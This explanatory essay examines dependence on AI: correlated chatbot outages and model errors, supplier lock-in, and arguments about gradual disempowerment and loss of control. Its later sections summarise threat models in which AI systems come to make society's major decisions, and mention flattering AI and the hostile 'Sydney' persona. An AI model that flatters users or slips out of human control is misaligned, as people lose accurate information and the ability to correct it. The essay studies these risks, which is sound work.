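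It is unclear whether Google's Gemini also failed. Hundreds of users reported trouble, but Google did not confirm an outage and its status page listed none. Monitor puts Gemini's trouble between 7:45 and 8:15 Pacific time, almost exactly when ChatGPT had its routing error. People leaving ChatGPT may have overloaded Gemini, but nobody has shown this. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) nevertheless includes Gemini among disruptions "confirmed by the companies".

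There is good reason to suspect that the failures of Claude and Grok were linked. They began seven minutes apart, and SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Anthropic, one of its partners, rents the Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. But Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it did not say whether the Memphis outage had affected Claude.

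The evidence for a link to ChatGPT is much weaker. None of the big cloud companies reported an outage that morning, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* relays a theory that people who couldn't use Claude or Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it, but OpenAI blamed its 2026 outage on a routing error and did not mention a surge in traffic. A similar rush may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity had trouble on the same morning, as Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes.

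### How often AI services fail

Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, analysed 3.72 million American problem reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of those 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

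By this measure, Claude had a major disruption on 43% of the days in that quarter, but the measure exaggerates the problems of a fast-growing service. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, and those months make up more than 40% of the whole period, which lowers its median. When a service has many more users, a minor fault can produce ten times the old number of reports. ChatGPT already had a high median, so it had few disruption days even though it had four of the five largest spikes, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. The data are poor evidence about which service is most reliable, though they are good evidence that more people were noticing failures.

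User reports don't measure economic damage either. A student who can't finish an essay and a hospital that can't sort its patients may each send one report, while a company whose software calls an AI model automatically may send none. A programmer who takes an early lunch and finishes the work that afternoon loses almost nothing. To estimate what an outage cost, researchers would need to know which work stopped, what people did instead and how much of the stopped work they made up later.

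### Why a second supplier may fail too

The obvious protection against an outage is a second supplier. Suppose two services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or less than an hour a year.

Now suppose a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a fault they share, such as an outage at a data centre they both rent. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one shared fault disables several supposedly separate systems. The shared fault takes down both services 0.1% of the time. Their other failures, about 0.9% each, overlap by chance about 0.008% of the time. In total, both services are down about 0.11% of the time, nearly eleven times as often as if their failures were independent.

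| Arrangement | Hours a year with no service |
|---|---|
| One service | 87.6 |
| Two independent services | 0.9 |
| Two services that share a tenth of their downtime | 9.5 |
| Three services that share a tenth of their downtime | 8.8 |
| Two services that share a twentieth of their downtime | 5.2 |

In this example, a second supplier still cuts the time without service from 88 hours to nine and a half. A third supplier with the same weakness saves less than one more hour, whereas halving the downtime from the shared fault saves more than four. A company that already has two suppliers should therefore find out what they have in common before it pays for a third.

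Shared faults are often hidden from the customer. In October 2025, failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses disrupted AI services for people who may never have bought anything from either company. Two products can also depend on the same AI company. On 2 June 2026, a single incident at OpenAI affected ChatGPT, Codex and the interface through which other companies' software uses its models (OpenAI, 2026). A firm whose backup for ChatGPT was built on OpenAI's models could have lost both.

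The same arithmetic does not prove that the September outages had a common cause, because the result depends heavily on how often each service is in trouble. If ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were each in trouble 1% of the time, independently, all three would coincide for only about half a minute a year, and an overlap of 34 minutes would look almost impossible. If each were in trouble 3% of the time, they would coincide for 14 minutes a year. And if the Memphis outage did take down both Claude and Grok, the only coincidence would be that ChatGPT failed on the same morning. That would not be very surprising, since two independent problems that each occupy 1% of the year overlap for almost an hour a year.

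### When models make the same mistakes

AI systems can also fail together while running normally. Suppose the clinic buys a second triage tool to check the first, and each misses 1% of serious cases. If their mistakes are independent, both tools will miss the same case about once in every 10,000 serious cases, but if they share a tenth of their mistakes, this will happen about eleven times. An outage is obvious, but when two tools make the same mistake, a nurse sees matching scores and has more reason to trust them.

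Language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, and the models are now old. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a model from another supplier is an independent check.

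Shared errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has a 0.24% chance of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same screening model in the same way, the chance is 30%. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with the shared model, far more good applicants are rejected by all five and have nowhere else to apply.

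A fault at one supplier can have a similar effect without causing an outage. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that the company began investigating only in late August, as complaints grew more frequent. A customer who checked one Claude-based product against another during those weeks might have got bad answers from both.

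A company can test for shared mistakes before it chooses a second model. It can run the candidate on past cases that the first model got wrong and count how many it gets right. A model that is wrong 4% of the time overall but gets 80% of those cases right may be a better checker than one that is wrong 2% of the time but gets 30% of them right.

### Removing a supplier

Replacing a supplier permanently is harder than getting through a short outage. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) summarises a 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees on American companies that use Chinese AI models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The companies, which include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy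 to customise. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

The report combines a fear of Chinese suppliers with a concern about lock-in, but these need different remedies. If a supplier deliberately hid harmful behaviour in a model, that would be misuse, and inspecting the models and keeping them out of sensitive systems are reasonable precautions against it. Lock-in can happen without bad intentions, as a company adapts a model to its own data, writes instructions that suit the model's quirks and builds other software around its output. This work would be just as hard to undo with an American model.

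Downloadable weights protect a company from some kinds of dependence. Once the company has a copy, the developer can't switch the model off or raise its price, as the supplier of an online service can. The company may still lose access to improved versions, and its own government could forbid it to use the copy.

The chairs' estimate of years is a warning from politicians who want to restrict these models, not a measurement. But removal has been slow before. In 2020 Congress set up a programme to help small American phone companies replace equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Many had not finished by the end of 2024, partly because Congress had at first provided less than half of the money they needed. Replacing a model should be quicker, since it doesn't involve replacing equipment on phone masts, but a company that uses a model in hundreds of internal tools would have to find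 and retest each tool.

A ban on Chinese models would also leave American companies with fewer suppliers, which would make a common-cause failure more damaging. Preventing sabotage may justify that risk, but the case for a ban should account for it.

### Backups and exit plans

After the September outages, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies should use several models, prepare fallback workflows, and trace their dependencies beyond AI providers to the infrastructure underneath. This is sensible, but a second supplier helps only if it has spare capacity. Suppose an AI service has 20% spare capacity and its rival is three times as large. If the rival fails and a tenth of its users switch, traffic at the smaller service rises by 30%, more than it can handle. Companies can pay to reserve capacity. They can also send the second supplier a small share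 of their ordinary work to find problems before an emergency.

Another option is to run a model with downloadable weights on the organisation's own computers. A local model at the clinic would keep working if the supplier or the internet connection failed, though not in a power cut. It might be less capable than the usual tool, but it would only have to be good enough for a few hours. Somebody there would have to maintain it, and a small clinic may find it cheaper to keep two nurses who can triage by hand. Human triage has another advantage, because nurses probably make different mistakes from the tool.

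A paper protocol or a local model can cover an outage of a few hours, but if a supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws a product, its customers need an exit plan. The most important number in the plan is how long switching takes. If a company needs nine months to replace a model and its contract lets the supplier withdraw it with 90 days' notice, the company could go six months without a working system. It can negotiate a longer notice period or make switching faster. A few hundred past cases with known right answers would speed up switching, because the company could use them to test a replacement in days.

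Financial regulators already require some of this. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology providers. Before signing a contract for an important service, they must consider whether it would make them too dependent on one provider. They must also have, and test, exit plans for the services that support their critical or important functions.

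The Act also gives European supervisors direct oversight of providers they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none that mainly develops AI models. The rules affect AI developers that are not on the list indirectly, through the terms banks must put in their contracts.

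The registers may be the most useful part, because only a supervisor can see that two hundred banks rely on the same supplier. Similarly, each bank's exit plan can be sound on its own, but the banks may all plan to move to the same alternative provider, which has room for only a few of them. A supervisor with all the plans could add up the capacity they assume and ask the provider whether it has that much.

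## How dependence could become a catastrophe

When the clinic's triage tool fails, patients can go to a hospital across town, and the director can hire nurses who trained elsewhere. The harm stays limited because plenty of people outside the clinic don't depend on the tool. Several researchers argue that this outside help could disappear if whole societies came to depend on AI as heavily as the clinic does. In the worst outcomes they describe, people permanently lose the ability to shape their own future, or even die out, without anyone intending it.

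### The argument step by step

1. *Delegating makes sense for each person or organisation.* AI does a task better or more cheaply, so a manager hands it over.
2. *Competition penalises those who abstain.* Companies that keep people in charge lose customers to companies that don't.
3. *Human alternatives disappear.* People stop learning the work, and employers stop paying for it.
4. *Institutions need people less.* Companies can produce goods, and governments can raise taxes and keep order, with little human labour.
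5. *People lose the means to change course.* They may still own shares and cast votes, but they can't use them to take decisions back from AI at a bearable cost.

There is good evidence that organisations already delegate to AI for sensible reasons. In Sweden, for example, AI helped radiologists find more cancers with less work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how many such choices, each of them rational, could add up to a general loss of human ability. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes the extreme case, where a person can either accept the AI's decision or insist on their own and get a worse result. There is very little evidence that dependence would go that far.

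The evidence on competition is decent for some markets. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) compares a company that refuses to adopt AI to a clothing maker that still uses manual looms. Competition can shift an economy toward companies run by AI even if no manager changes their mind. Suppose companies run by AI have 10% of a market and grow 15% a year, while companies run by people have 90% and grow 5%. The AI-run companies will have 52% of the market after 25 years and 91% after 50. By then the companies run by people will be more than eleven times their original size, so their managers may not feel anything has gone wrong.

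These growth rates are invented, and the gap would close if customers preferred human service or a law required it. A public hospital or a court also faces much weaker competition than a clothing maker. The pressure may be greatest between armies. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who accept a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons because they expect a 99% chance of losing a war without them. Competition could also matter long before AI can do whole jobs. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who work without AI will first have to compete with people who use it.

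Whether human alternatives will disappear is less certain, because trials on skill loss have had conflicting results and most were short. But people may abandon a skill before AI can replace it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, since AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Hospitals kept training radiologists and still needed them years later. If students had followed Hinton's advice, the resulting shortage would have pushed hospitals to rely on AI before it was ready.

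The last two steps are mostly conjecture. Some governments need their citizens' labour less than others do, but no country runs without it. Individual organisations have found it too costly to stop using a system, but no society has lost the ability to reverse its use of AI. The equations discussed earlier show only that a society could get stuck in dependence under certain assumptions.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step in such an argument needs its own evidence. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. A person can therefore think that every step is likely and that the catastrophe is still unlikely.

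### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It starts with two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well today. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that none of them can work without people, so each has to keep enough people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second protection because we have never seen a society without it.

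Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what former workers want. But labour's share held steady through electrification and the arrival of computers, which is evidence against expecting this soon. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, which AI may also be able to do.

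Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became part of later models' training data, and other companies' models could then imitate the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so the example shows only that a persona can pass from one model to another.

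Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and soldiers could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The best evidence that this need affects how governments behave comes from countries that live on oil revenue, where governments that don't need their citizens' taxes tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and protected by automated police might behave similarly. But Norway became a major oil producer in the 1970s and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. That is some reason to strengthen democratic institutions before AI takes over much of the work, though Norway's government also still needs its citizens' labour.

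Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence in one area can be used to harm another as easily as to protect it. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same.

Government policies that successfully protect people from the effects of AI can also give the government more power over them. Suppose AI eliminates most wages, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but people who used to fund the government through their taxes now depend on it for their rent. If the government later restricts the right to protest, they have less bargaining power than they did as taxpayers. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made news to protect its citizens gains more control over what they read.

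Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, like the companies in the example that grew elevenfold but ended up with 9% of the market. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment requires the much stronger assumption that those businesses use their wealth for something other than benefiting human owners.

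### Other accounts of the danger

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) contains an earlier and much-quoted account. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which predicts that people will let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and society is so dependent on the machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy condemned Kaczynski's murders but saw "some merit" in the reasoning. Joy's own fears were mainly about technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered organisms and tiny robots.

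Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar growing dependence, which they call *enfeeblement*. As AI makes the world faster and more complex, relying on it even more may be the only practical way to cope. People then have little reason to learn anything, and they lose their understanding of how civilisation works. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with disempowerment, in which people lose their leverage but may keep their abilities. For example, a skilled nurse whom no hospital needs can still triage patients but can't win a pay rise by threatening to leave. Practising without AI would help against enfeeblement, but it wouldn't give the nurse any leverage.

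*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's imagined 2040, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations worsen one another. Dependence on AI is only part of this scenario, because criminals and terrorists also use AI to attack power grids and develop pathogens.

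Bales makes a related argument about a *polycrisis*, a set of harms that do more damage together than they would separately, and explains why they would. AI-driven inequality could cause unrest, repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, rich people could shield themselves from problems they have the power to fix, and disinformation could stop people agreeing on what is happening. Each of these would leave society less able to deal with the next problem. COVID-19 had this effect in Britain, where at its peak it left hospitals with little capacity for anything else.

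One of the catastrophes Bales considers, "systemic control loss", closely resembles gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, AI systems make most major decisions, but they pursue the interests of particular companies or countries, or easily measured targets such as economic output, at the expense of what people care about. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on ways things could go wrong. Bales also notes that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

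| Account | What people lose | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski, quoted by Joy | The option of switching the machines off | Machines in effective control |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Skills and understanding | Complete dependence on AI |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Leverage over the economy, culture and the state | Permanent loss of influence, possibly extinction |
| Kasirzadeh | Society's resilience | A shock, then irreversible collapse |
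| Bales | Society's capacity to solve problems | Extreme concentration of power, systemic control loss or AI takeover |

### Collapse, lost influence and comfortable dependence

These accounts lead to outcomes that differ in what happens to people and in what would prevent it.

In a *collapse*, the AI systems that run essential services fail, and nobody can run those services without them. The outages described earlier lasted hours, but a collapse would require a failure that spread across power, food and payments and outlasted people's supplies. War could also cause a collapse. In a story by Hendrycks and colleagues, rival armies let AI retaliate automatically because people react too slowly, and a false alarm starts a war that is over before anyone understands how it began. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that people with impaired judgment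 might also mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations.

A collapse could kill an enormous number of people without being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Survivors could also have a future worth having without rebuilding today's institutions. Anyone who predicts extinction or permanent collapse therefore has to explain why survival and recovery would fail everywhere.

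In a *lasting loss of influence*, basic services keep running and elections still take place, but their results have little effect because AI systems make the important decisions and overruling them would do too much harm. There may be no single day on which people lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent and people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

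In *comfortable dependence*, people have lost the same influence but are content. AI systems provide for them well, and most would vote to keep the arrangement.

Precautions against one outcome may do little to prevent another, and can make it more likely. Manual backups and food stores would help people survive a collapse but would do little for citizens whose votes no longer matter. More reliable AI would make a collapse less likely, but it could also encourage people to delegate more and so lose more influence.

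### Whether comfortable dependence is a harm

Many people already rely on experts for decisions they don't want to make. Most airline passengers can't fly a plane, for example, and few people think this is a tragedy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to a better decision-maker could be a grave mistake. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could even be good from an impartial point of view. Barnett compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people regret.

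The comparison is weaker than it looks because the power aristocrats lost passed to other people, many of whom had been badly treated. If power passes to AI systems, it is unclear whether anyone's gain would make up for the loss.

The opposite view also has a long history. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century political thinker, on a mild and provident government that would keep its people "in perpetual childhood". Kaczynski similarly warns about people who are happy but not free.

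*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a distinction from an earlier paper by Bales. AI could *dominate* people by exercising power over them, *incapacitate* them by undermining their power to get what they want, or *disenfranchise* them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Comfortably dependent people might escape the first two, since the AI gives them what they want, but they would still be disenfranchised. Reasonable people disagree about whether having a say matters to people apart from its results, and whether disenfranchisement harms them depends on the answer.

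If people approve of depending on AI, their approval deserves some weight, but how much depends on how they came to approve. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, those systems could also have led them to approve. Their approval would be more convincing if they had heard the best arguments against dependence, knew what life was like without it and could give it up without too much hardship. People who accept dependence also decide for their grandchildren, who may want something else.

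Even someone who cares only about comfort has a reason to keep dependence on AI reversible. Suppose there is a 2% chance each decade that the AI begins to go wrong in a way that only people could correct. The chance that this happens at least once is 18% over a century and 87% over a thousand years. If people can still intervene, they may suffer for a few years and then recover, but otherwise the first such problem could be permanent. Comfortable dependence is therefore not a catastrophe, and may not be a harm at all, as long as people can reverse it. If they can't, everyone's future depends on the AI continuing to work well.

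### Objections and replies

**People would resist.** Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but almost none that slows it down. In their scenarios people are onlookers, but in the past people have fought technologies that threatened them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get protection from AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier workers did.

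This is a good objection to any prediction that people will become dependent without a struggle. But the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a brief effect. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because studios still needed writers. If a studio could make the same programmes without them, a strike would do it little harm. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI-assisted police could predict and stop protests. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before people have lost their leverage. Even Jedlička's forecast includes serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

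**Owners and voters would keep control.** *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can have economic power without wages, by owning the companies that use AI, having AI invest their money and taxing what AI earns. According to the paper, most people could lose influence, but there is no reason to think the leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies would lose theirs unless the AI had goals of its own. On this view, the real danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power.

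Replying to the critique, Kulveit argues that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can outlast real power. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how it is raised or spent. Another commenter objects that English kings lost their power through open conflict, not gradual drift. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and a revolution removed James II. The example therefore shows that a ruler can keep a title long after losing power, but not that the ruler would fail to notice the loss.

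Even if the critique is right about the leaders, the outcome would be terrible for everyone else. It would be misuse of AI if the leaders seized power on purpose, and a dependence harm if they merely let markets replace everyone else, which is possible according to the critique.

**Competition would supply alternatives.** If one AI company serves people badly, customers can switch to another, and if one country delegates too much to AI, others can learn from its mistakes. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. A slower country might keep human doctors and officials whom others could learn from or hire.

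But switching from one AI company to another doesn't make a society less dependent on AI, and competition also penalises people who abstain. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that hold back to protect human influence will fall behind, so that the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least say. Whether this happens depends on how much of an advantage delegating to AI gives, which nobody knows. The critique offers a different hope, that the few countries and companies that lead in AI could agree on limits. That hope is in tension with the hope for competition, because having more rivals gives people more alternatives but makes an agreement harder.

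**Aligned AI would protect people.** An aligned AI does what its developers or users want. According to the critique, such an AI could warn people that they were losing control and help them coordinate to prevent it. It could also help researchers align later systems even better.

The risk depends heavily on whom the AI is aligned with. Kulveit says a government's AI could serve the government as an institution, and officials might end up approving whatever it recommends. Or, he says, it could serve the president personally, which would be a step towards dictatorship. Neither arrangement necessarily protects citizens. Companies may also have little reason to sell an AI that gives unwelcome warnings. The critique itself explores a scenario in which truthful AI loses customers because people prefer AI that flatters them. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence for this, as users gave higher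 ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them.

The critique nevertheless guesses that everyone losing power to aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay in the newsletter thezvi, treats that loss of power as the default outcome if nothing worse happens first. Neither view is based on data. If the critique is right, the most likely versions of gradual disempowerment involve misaligned goals or a small group in power, and dependence mainly makes them harder to stop.

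### Signs that would test the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, with better evidence and better AI to help them. This is true as long as taking decisions back from AI doesn't become harder too quickly. One way to tell is to watch whether organisations ever reverse a major delegation, and how hard they find it.

Some institutions have reversed their reliance on automated systems. In August 2020, after England had cancelled its A-level exams because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set students' grades. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days after the results came out the government went back to the teachers' grades. The algorithm was far simpler than modern AI, but the case shows that a quick reversal is possible when the harm is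 obvious, ministers have to worry about voters, and a fallback such as the teachers' grades is ready. In 2025 the Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer-service staff again, after its chief executive concluded that its reliance on AI had lowered the quality of service. It could do so because plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

A low number of reversals would not prove much, because people rarely take back work that AI does well. A more informative study would follow organisations that have said they want to take work back and record how many succeed, how long they need and what it costs.

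| What to watch | The argument is advancing if | The argument is failing if |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reverse a delegation | They become slower and more expensive, or fail | Organisations keep succeeding at a bearable cost |
| Labour's share of national income | It falls far below its usual level and political rights weaken too | It holds, or it falls and rights stay strong |
| Strikes and protests about AI | They stop winning concessions | They still change what companies and governments do |
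| Countries that delegate less | They fall behind and give up their limits | They stay prosperous and keep their limits |
| Literacy, numeracy and attention, tested without AI | They decline most where people rely most on AI | They hold steady despite heavy use |

*ARCHES* proposed tracking basic abilities like these so that a widespread decline would not go unnoticed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision and how complex laws have become. Legal complexity is a poor measure by itself, because tax codes were already hard to understand before AI. The share of decisions made by AI is also ambiguous, because a company could let AI make nearly all its decisions and still be able to take them back within a week. A government could directly test its ability to take back control by holding a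 shutdown drill for one automated service each year and publishing what it cost.

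## Why the origin of a harm can matter more than its scale

A harm's *origin* is how it comes about and whether anyone intended it, while its *scale* is how many people it affects, how badly and for how long. A bad week at one clinic and a catastrophe in which people permanently lost their influence could share a cause, and the clinic's director can do something about that cause this year. Sorting AI risks by how much damage they could do would separate the two, because the catastrophe would be far worse.

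### Two ways to sort risks

*The AI Risk Spectrum* classifies risks by cause and, separately, by severity. The cause axis divides them into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks arise as AI becomes part of complex social systems, without any single actor intending them. Dependence belongs mostly in this group. Classifying risks by cause is meant to help find where an intervention would work.

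The severity axis is for setting priorities. Local harms affect particular people or communities, catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential harms permanently reduce humanity's potential.

Other researchers grade a single kind of risk by scale alone. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort loss of control over AI by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They distinguish three degrees:

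- *Deviation* causes some harm but less than about $1.4 billion in damage. They took this figure from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted it for inflation.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that different degrees of loss of control call for different legal duties and responses. Lawmakers who confuse these degrees may overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious crises.

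Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control, and charted the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They used that estimate for both severity and persistence, so the chart's two axes show the same information and every scenario lies on one diagonal line. They concede that severity and persistence are not always equivalent. Dependence is a good example, because a hospital that can't work during an afternoon's software outage may lose little money but need months to retrain its staff. Retraining also falls outside their idea of persistence, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, not standing the fallen ones back up.

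### Three equally costly shutdowns

Suppose three hospitals use an AI system to assign beds and staff. Each closes to new patients for three days and loses $12 million.

Criminals lock the first hospital out of its system. At the second, a faulty update sends patients to beds that are already occupied. At the third, the supplier switches the system off for six hours of maintenance that it announced a month earlier. Nobody there remembers how to assign beds by hand, and once the system returns, the staff need three days to work out where each patient is.

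A severity scale would give all three the same grade. The table shows how much of the $12 million each remedy would have saved on average. The numbers are invented.

| Cause of the shutdown | Better security | Testing updates first | Practising manual procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | $8 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Software fault | $0 | $8 million | $4 million |
| Lost manual procedures | $0 | $0 | $11 million |

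If managers knew only the size of the loss and thought the three causes equally likely, their best choice would be to practise manual procedures, which would save $6.3 million on average. If they knew the cause and chose the best remedy for it, they would save $9 million on average. Knowing the cause is therefore worth an average of $2.7 million per shutdown, before counting the cost of the remedies.

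The origin also shows who has to act. The police can look for the criminals, and the second hospital's supplier can fix its update. At the third hospital there is nobody to arrest and nothing to repair in the software, so its own managers have to restore the procedures.

Practising manual procedures helps in every case in the table, because dependence also made the attack and the fault more damaging. A hospital that can take only one precaution might reasonably choose this one before it knows what will go wrong.

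### What an early diagnosis is worth

People often learn the cause of a harm before they learn its full extent. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, including many in hospitals. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated the next day that 8.5 million computers had crashed, and several days later the insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies had lost $5.4 billion. Engineers needed to choose a remedy well before those figures were available.

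The same cause can also produce harms of very different sizes. If one hospital has lost its manual procedures, a short outage on a quiet morning may delay ten patients. If every hospital in the region has lost them and they all use one supplier, the same outage could close them all. Ranking incidents only by damage would give the quiet-morning outage low priority, even though it warns the hospital of the problem while little harm has been done. In aviation, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA since 1976, so that investigators can find hazards before they kill anyone.

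Scale can still change which remedy is practical. If every hospital has lost a skill, the cause is the same as it would be at a single hospital, but the problem is too big for any one hospital's managers to fix, so a government may have to pay for years of training.

The origins of a harm can also be hard to separate. Stix and colleagues grouped their scenarios by outcome because most involved several mechanisms, often one setting off another, that they could not consistently tell apart. They also recommend limiting where an AI system works, what it can reach and what it may do without permission. These limits reduce the damage whether the system is misaligned or broken, so they can be applied without knowing the origin.

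This is a good reason to take such precautions before anyone knows what will go wrong, but a weaker reason to ignore the cause afterwards. Tighter permissions would not have helped the third hospital, because its system never did anything it shouldn't have.

### When scale matters more

During the shutdowns, an ambulance dispatcher needs to know how many patients must go elsewhere and for how long, and can find out later whether criminals or a bad update closed the hospital. If a patient dies on the longer journey, the loss is the same in either case, and it would be unfair to give the family less help because nobody meant any harm.

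A government with a limited budget also has to compare harms with different origins. If attacks close fifty hospitals a year and lost procedures close two, it should spend more on preventing attacks, unless they are much harder to prevent.

Intent can take years to establish. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck had to replace its computers immediately, whoever was to blame. It claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, some of whom argued that their policies excluded warlike acts. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, and the remaining parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

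Insurers need to know the likely size of a loss to set a price and make sure they can pay. But the Merck case shows that they also care about its origin. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. These policies may still cover a small state-backed attack or a large criminal one.

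### How the law uses both

Criminal law gives great weight to intent, even when the harm is the same. Killing someone deliberately is usually murder, killing them through gross carelessness may be manslaughter, and killing them in an unavoidable accident is usually no crime. Someone who attempts murder can go to prison for many years even if they hurt no one.

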